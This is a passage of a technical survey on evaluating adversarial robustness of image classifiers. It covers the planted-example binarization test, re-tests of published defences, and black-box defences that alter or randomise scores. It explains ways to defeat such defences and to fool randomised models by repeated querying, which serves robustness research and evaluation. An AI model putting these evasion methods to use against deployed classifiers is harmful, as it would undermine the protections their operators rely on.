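| 5 | 9 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

In one and two dimensions, PGD with 20 starts did about as well as the grid or better. By six dimensions, it missed 17% of the vulnerable images and random sampling missed 19%, while the grid missed none. On the undefended network, PGD with 20 starts found every vulnerable image at every dimension. The growing gap between the grid and random sampling is odd, because both spread the same number of points over the same slice, and Lucas and colleagues don't explain it. They also report shares without the number of vulnerable images, so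 a difference of a few hundredths could be just one or two images.

An adversarial example in the slice is also in the full ε-ball, so any that the search finds is valid. Finding none is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a slice covers very little of the ball. If the directions are random, the earlier result of Fawzi and colleagues implies that the distance to a flat boundary is about √(3,072/6), or 23, times greater within a six-dimensional slice than in the full space. With a budget of 0.5, the slice typically reaches only boundaries within about 0.022 of the image. This search would almost certainly miss the error that the ordinary CIFAR-10 network discussed earlier had at a distance of 0.12 from one image.

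PGD's performance in the slice may also differ from its performance in the full space. With only six directions, it can get stuck at points it could have escaped with all 3,072. It may instead find every adversarial example in a slice because the slice excludes the part of the ball where the gradients are misleading. Subspace Grid-sweep can show that gradient-based attacks miss adversarial examples on a particular network, but finding no missed examples is weak evidence of robustness.

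### Planting an adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) introduces a test with a known answer in the full ε-ball. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues change the network so that an adversarial example definitely exists near each image, then check whether the attack finds it. They call this the binarization test because the changed network has only two classes.

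The test leaves most of the defence alone. An image classifier usually ends in a simple linear layer, which turns the features computed by the earlier layers into class scores. The test replaces only this last layer, so whatever was obstructing the gradients in the earlier layers still obstructs them. For each test image, it works like this:

1. Draw 999 random points from inside the ε-ball, a little way in from its edge, and one point from a corner of the l∞ cube.
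2. Run these points and the original image through all the layers except the last, and record their features.
3. Train a new linear layer that puts the original image and the 999 inner points in class 0 and the corner point in class 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Scale the new layer's scores to the same range as the old ones, in case unusually large or small scores were part of what stopped the attack.
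5. Move the new decision boundary almost all the way to the corner point, which makes the adversarial region as small as possible.
6. Run the attack from the original evaluation on the new network, starting from the original image.

The corner point is within the budget and has a different label from the original image, so it is an adversarial example. An attack fails if it finds neither this point nor any other in class 1. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

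#### What random sampling adds to the test

An attack can score highly just because the planted examples are easy to find, so the test also includes a random-sampling baseline with roughly as many draws as the attack makes queries. The experiments used 200 points from inside the cube and 200 from its corners. If the attack scores no better than this baseline, following the gradient has not helped.

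The random baseline also helps to set the test's difficulty, which increases with more inner points and decreases with more planted points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack scores nearly perfectly. Almost any attack could eventually pass this way, so a pass counts only if the random baseline scores well below the attack.

For one defence, the random draws succeeded more than 75% of the time, even after Zimmermann and colleagues raised the number of inner points to 9,999. This is probably because corner noise is about 1.7 times as strong as uniform noise from inside the cube. If the new layer learns to recognise strong noise in general, it puts almost every corner in class 1, and points like the planted one are no longer rare.

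The standard random-sampling check may succeed even when the baseline is low. If one draw in 10,000 is a hit, 400 draws find one about 4% of the time, which makes the planted example look well hidden. But 100,000 draws would almost certainly find it. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report results for longer runs, though the test could easily measure what the standard check can detect.

#### Eleven failures out of thirteen

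Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven evaluations failed, including that of k-Winners-Take-All. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two after the test had cast doubt on them.

One of the two was a training method with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. Its attack found the planted example on only 4% of images because a bug in the code let some of the network's internal statistics keep changing during the attack. Fixing this and raising PGD from 20 steps to 75 brought the test score to 1.0 and cut the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

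The other was a detector, which rejects images that look adversarial. An attack has to produce a wrong label without being rejected, so the test plants only points that the detector accepts. In a second, inverted version, the attack has to find points that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. This evaluation scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and lowered the reported robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

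Two bad evaluations passed the planted test. One was the defence with the easy random baseline. In the other, the attack worked, but its creators had wrongly used it to try to move images away from the label the network predicted rather than the correct one. On images the network already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test can't detect this error because the rebuilt network always labels the original image correctly.

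All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so the experiment can't show how often the test would fail a sound one. The closest substitutes for sound evaluations are the improved attacks that broke the defences, and four of the 13 still scored below the pass mark of 0.95. Zimmermann and colleagues think that better attacks on these four defences probably exist. That is plausible, but a planted example can also be harder to find than a natural one, so a score slightly below the pass mark doesn't prove that an evaluation is bad.

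A defence by Mustafa and colleagues shows that the test can distinguish between attacks of different strength. Robust accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under a better version of PGD, and 0.71% under FAB, the boundary-seeking attack in AutoAttack. As the test became harder, the scores of both PGD attacks fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0.

The test works with any attack, including black-box attacks. If Square Attack finds no adversarial examples for a defence but can find planted ones behind the same layers, the attack is less likely to be unsuited to the defence. It could still be unsuited, because natural adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones.

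### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The planted-example test has been applied to a more recent defence. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without adversarial training. These results were for l∞ attacks at 8/255 with AutoAttack. Some adversarial training raised them to about 78% and 51%, which would have been 5 and 9 percentage points above the best existing results.

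The defence makes copies of the image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, and adds noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. The network processes all four copies together. The defence then makes a separate prediction from each of several layers, on the theory that an attack that fools the last layer often doesn't fool the earlier ones. To combine the predictions, it first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates. It then takes, say, the third-highest score for each class instead of the average, so that one badly fooled layer can't decide the outcome.

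The random changes make the gradients stochastic. The ranking can also disrupt the gradients, because the score for each class depends mainly on whichever layer is at the chosen rank, and a small change to the image can put a different layer there.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had another reason to trust their result. Attacks on their network produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, and they hypothesised that a network with this property is also robust. The recognisable changes look like good evidence that the gradients are meaningful.

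*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) reports a re-test that reached the opposite conclusion. The planted-example test gave a score of 60%, below the pass mark of 95%, even though every image had an adversarial example. The re-test then used attacks adapted to the defence, and robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The original paper had reported 72% on CIFAR-10. The network's gradients could therefore produce recognisable images and still fail to lead to adversarial examples for about half of the CIFAR-10 test set.

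Those figures were corrected after the first version of the re-test turned out to have a serious bug of its own. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the re-test's code allowed changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the permitted budget. Fort argued that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attacks stay within the budget. The corrected results of 11% and 14% are compatible with that, since they are well above zero, but they are only upper bounds and are far below the original claims.

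The planted-example test is meant to detect attacks that are too weak, so it would not catch this bug. An attack that exceeds the distortion budget could even get a perfect score. Measuring the distortion of every adversarial example before counting it as a success takes one line of code and would have caught the error immediately.

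## Defences that make black-box checks fail

A black-box search chooses its next step by comparing the network's outputs. A defence that corrupts those outputs can stop the search without removing any adversarial examples, much as a rounding step stops PGD. Carlini and colleagues warned of this in 2019 and named randomised networks as the most common cause. Square Attack later did badly on such networks in the AutoAttack tests.

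### Noise on every query

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) studies a very simple defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise to the image at each query and classifies the noisy copy. Square Attack keeps a proposal if it lowers the correct class's lead, but under this defence the two leads it compares are computed with different noise.

Suppose a proposal really lowers the lead by 0.1, and the noise gives each reported lead a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two reported leads then has a standard deviation of 0.71, so comparing them gives the wrong result 44% of the time, little better than chance. Averaging 100 answers for each image reduces the error rate to 8%, but each comparison then takes 200 queries.

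Qin and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong comparison is at most 2Lν√d/|h|. Here ν is the noise level, d is the number of input values, h is the true change in the lead, and L is the fastest rate at which the lead can change with l2 distance. This upper limit guarantees that very small noise hardly hinders the attacker, but not that larger noise protects the network.

With noise of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, Square Attack failed on 30.1% of images within 10,000 queries. When it averaged ten outputs per step under the same limit, it failed on 12.1%, even though it could take only a tenth as many steps. On ImageNet, however, the failure rate of NES, a gradient-estimating attack, rose slightly with averaging, from 76.2% to 78.1%.

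Adding noise to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, without changing its weights, raised Square Attack's failure rate from 49.9% to 73.0%. Some of the increase could be real robustness, since averaging over noise can help a classifier, but the comparison used only query-based attacks, so it can't show how much.

Defenders can also add noise to a network's hidden layers. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) reports that this hinders label-only attacks as well as score-based ones. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) concentrates on randomised defences because earlier work had found randomness important against query-based attacks. The same randomness makes those attacks unreliable as a check on robustness.

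### Rounded and hidden scores

Rounding the reported scores removes the signal that a black-box attack follows. Take a two-class network that reports probabilities to two decimal places. If the correct class leads by 8 in the raw scores, the wrong class has a probability of 0.0003, which the network reports as 0.00. It reports the same value when the lead falls to 6. Square Attack rejects changes that leave the reported score the same, so it rejects any change that reduces the lead but leaves it above about 5.3.

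Score-based attacks can't run on a network that returns only a label. Random sampling and the Boundary Attack still work, because they don't use scores. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a label-only attack partly because a defence is less likely to block it by accident, although it is slower.

### Altered scores with the same label

Other defences return plausible scores that point the search the wrong way. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, describe an early version of AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), which Chen and colleagues published in 2022. It divides the possible leads into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope inside each one:

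reported lead = 2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L,

where L is the true lead and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 4, a true lead of 3 becomes 1 and a true lead of 1 becomes 3, so real progress looks like a setback. An attacker who knows this can simply maximise the reported lead. A later version therefore used a wavy curve that rises in some places and falls in others.

Two groups broke the wavy version by alternately minimising and maximising the lead, switching whenever progress stopped. Fu and colleagues cut its accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, raised Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%, though successful attacks needed an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115.

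Fu and colleagues' replacement, Dashed Line Defense, cuts each interval into thin slices. The reported lead rises with the true lead in half the slices and falls as the true lead rises in the rest, so an attacker can't reliably tell from the reported lead whether the true lead is growing or shrinking. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence "neither helps nor harms" against label-only attacks, because it doesn't move the decision boundary.

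If a defence does not change the label the network assigns to any input, the defended network has exactly the same adversarial examples as the undefended one, and so the same true robust accuracy. Any improvement in measured robust accuracy is what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues' defence, from July 2026, multiplies all the raw scores by a new random positive number for each query. The order of the classes doesn't change, so neither does the label. If the multiplier is uniform between 0.5 and 10, the top class's true lead of 5 can appear as anything from 2.5 to 50. A proposed change to the input that cuts the true lead from 5 to 4 looks like an improvement 61% of the time, while one that does nothing looks like an improvement half the time.

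The experiments used five attacks under the l∞ norm at ε = 0.05, with 10,000 queries per image. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 43.05%. NES's rate fell least, from 99.48% to 73.03%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Square Attack's rate fell from 100% to 48.52%.

Square Attack fooled the undefended ResNet-18 on every image it tried. The defended network gives the same labels, so its true robust accuracy on those images is zero, but a researcher who relied on Square Attack to test it would report a robust accuracy of about 57%.

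Doubling the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised Square Attack's success rate by only about two percentage points. A stuck search is a more likely explanation than "genuine robustness against the attack", which is how Dashtbani and colleagues interpret the result. Square Attack stores the lowest lead found so far, so one query with a small multiplier can produce a lead so low that better images fail to beat it. After 1,000 queries with multipliers of up to 1,000, the smallest multiplier so far is typically about 1.5, and only about one later query in a thousand gets a smaller one.

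Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attack that averages repeated answers from the model. It succeeded on 42.5% of images with ten answers per step and on 73.2% with 100. Even with 100 answers per step, about a quarter of the images still looked robust.

An attacker should be able to get around Random Logit Scaling with far fewer queries than averaging requires. AutoAttack's DLR loss stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same factor. In Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, the attacker receives the scaled raw scores, so Square Attack with this loss would get the same loss values as on the undefended network. Their adaptive tests of the defence used only averaging.

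They don't claim white-box robustness, and they ran no white-box attack on the defence. They say the defence is not effective against label-only attacks and has no certified guarantee.

### The gradient-confusion defence

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from October 2026, avoids randomness, so averaging can't undo it. For each query, the defence works like this:

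1. Compute the network's probabilities and the derivatives of its raw scores with respect to the image.
2. Work out which change to the reported probabilities would turn the gradient of the reported lead as far as possible from the true one.
3. Find probabilities that come close to this, while limiting the total change to about 0.5.
4. If the top class has changed, swap the two classes' probabilities back.

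The tests allowed only 1,000 queries per image. These are the success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

| Attack | No defence | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, l∞ | 99.38% | 30.71% |
| Square Attack, l2 | 87.76% | 4.15% |
| SignHunter, l∞ | 98.97% | 14.53% |
| Bandits, l∞ | 98.03% | 28.12% |
| Bandits, l2 | 82.68% | 0.94% |
| BruSLeAttack (changes few pixels) | 79.78% | 38.59% |

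The labels are again the same in both columns, so true robust accuracy under l∞ is below 1% on the attacked images, whereas Square Attack alone would give an estimate of 69%.

The proposed explanation for the drop is the angle between the true and reported gradients, which averaged 25° to 28° during Square Attack runs on ten CIFAR-10 images. For very small random steps, an angle of 27° causes the search to wrongly accept or reject 15% of proposals. That seems too few to explain the drop, and an attacker who followed the reported gradient would still make 89% as much progress per step as one who followed the true gradient. The altered scores may also jump between neighbouring images. Successful l∞ Square Attacks took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended network, so most attacks either succeeded early or failed.

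The adaptive tests are weak. They used a vision transformer on which plain Square Attack had succeeded 33.83% of the time under l∞. Averaging ten answers per step lowered this to 24.04%, as expected, since a deterministic defence gives the same answer ten times and the attack wastes nine queries out of ten. Alternating between minimising and maximising gave 30.12%. Both attacks did worse than the standard one, so neither had adapted to the defence. The evaluation included no label-only or white-box attacks, and the paper claims robustness only against attackers who use scores.

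### When the attacker really has only queries

The designers of these defences have a reasonable case. Many companies let customers query a model without giving them its weights. Qin and colleagues argue that such companies mainly face query-based attacks, and that adversarial training is a poor defence because it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Adding noise or rescaling scores almost entirely avoids both problems. Dashtbani and colleagues add that an attack needing far more queries is easier to detect.

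Under Carlini and colleagues' rules, an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model, so an attack that reads the weights does not refute a claim about attackers who can only query the model. The defender must also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, including how it uses random numbers, though freshly drawn numbers can themselves stay secret.

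Even against query-only attacks, a defence that changes scores but not labels can't raise the number of queries needed above what a label-only attack needs on the undefended network. Dashtbani and colleagues put that number in the thousands, while a score-based attack may need dozens. The increase is useful, but an operator could get the same protection by returning only labels. Returning altered scores is better only if customers can still use them, and on ImageNet the gradient-confusion defence moved an average of 29 percentage points of probability to different classes. A fair test of a claim about query-only attacks would measure how many queries the best attack of any kind needs, with and without the defence.

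Testing the stronger claim of white-box robustness requires removing the disturbance or averaging it out.

### Asking again until the answer is wrong

Randomness can also make a deployed network easier to fool. Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong label. If the network is right with probability p on each independent try, it gets all N tries right with probability p^N.

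If a randomised network classifies each of 1,000 images correctly 99% of the time, about 366 of them will produce no errors in 100 tries each (0.99^100 = 0.366). If the random numbers are instead fixed once, so that each image always gets the same answer, about 990 images will be classified correctly however often the attacker queries them.

Lucas and colleagues measured this effect on randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and divided the results into separate votes. They then compared the randomised version with one that reused the same noise for every prediction. The accuracy of the randomised version fell as the number of tries grew, while the fixed version's stayed level. The randomised version was less robust at every vote size they tried, including the 100 copies used in the original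 work. (Fixing the noise has a price, because the smoothing certificate no longer applies.)

This effect can cause false hits in a black-box search, as it does in random sampling, so an evaluator should query the final image many more times before counting it as adversarial.

### Removing the disturbance

An evaluator who has the code can fix a randomised defence's random seed, which an outside attacker can't do. This is the evaluator's most useful advantage against such a defence, because it makes every comparison between two images exact without extra queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that attacks succeed with the seed fixed. If an attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it works, the evaluator can gradually bring the randomness back and average over it.

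A success with a fixed seed shows that the attack works, but the image may not fool the network under other random draws. Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Under a gradient-based attack, robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when the defence alternated between two patterns, and 88% again with three. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, not the randomness. But averaging over three known patterns is easy, so an attack that does no better against three patterns than against fresh noise may be handling randomness badly. Testing whether images found with one pattern also fool the network under fresh noise would help to show which explanation is right.

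An evaluator who cannot control the random seed can instead average over repeated queries, and should increase the number of repeats until the success rate stops rising. On Random Logit Scaling, stopping at ten repeats would have missed a large part of the effect of averaging.

If a defence rounds or alters the scores, the evaluator should read the raw scores before the defence changes them. With Random Logit Scaling and gradient confusion, this amounts to attacking the undefended network, so both papers already report the result under "no defence". If the raw scores are unavailable, a label-only attack is the best substitute. Changing only the scores doesn't affect this attack or random sampling. If a defence also randomises the labels, as noise in the hidden layers does, the evaluator has to fix the seed first. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a randomised defence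 also evaluate a deterministic version, which would save later evaluators from building one.
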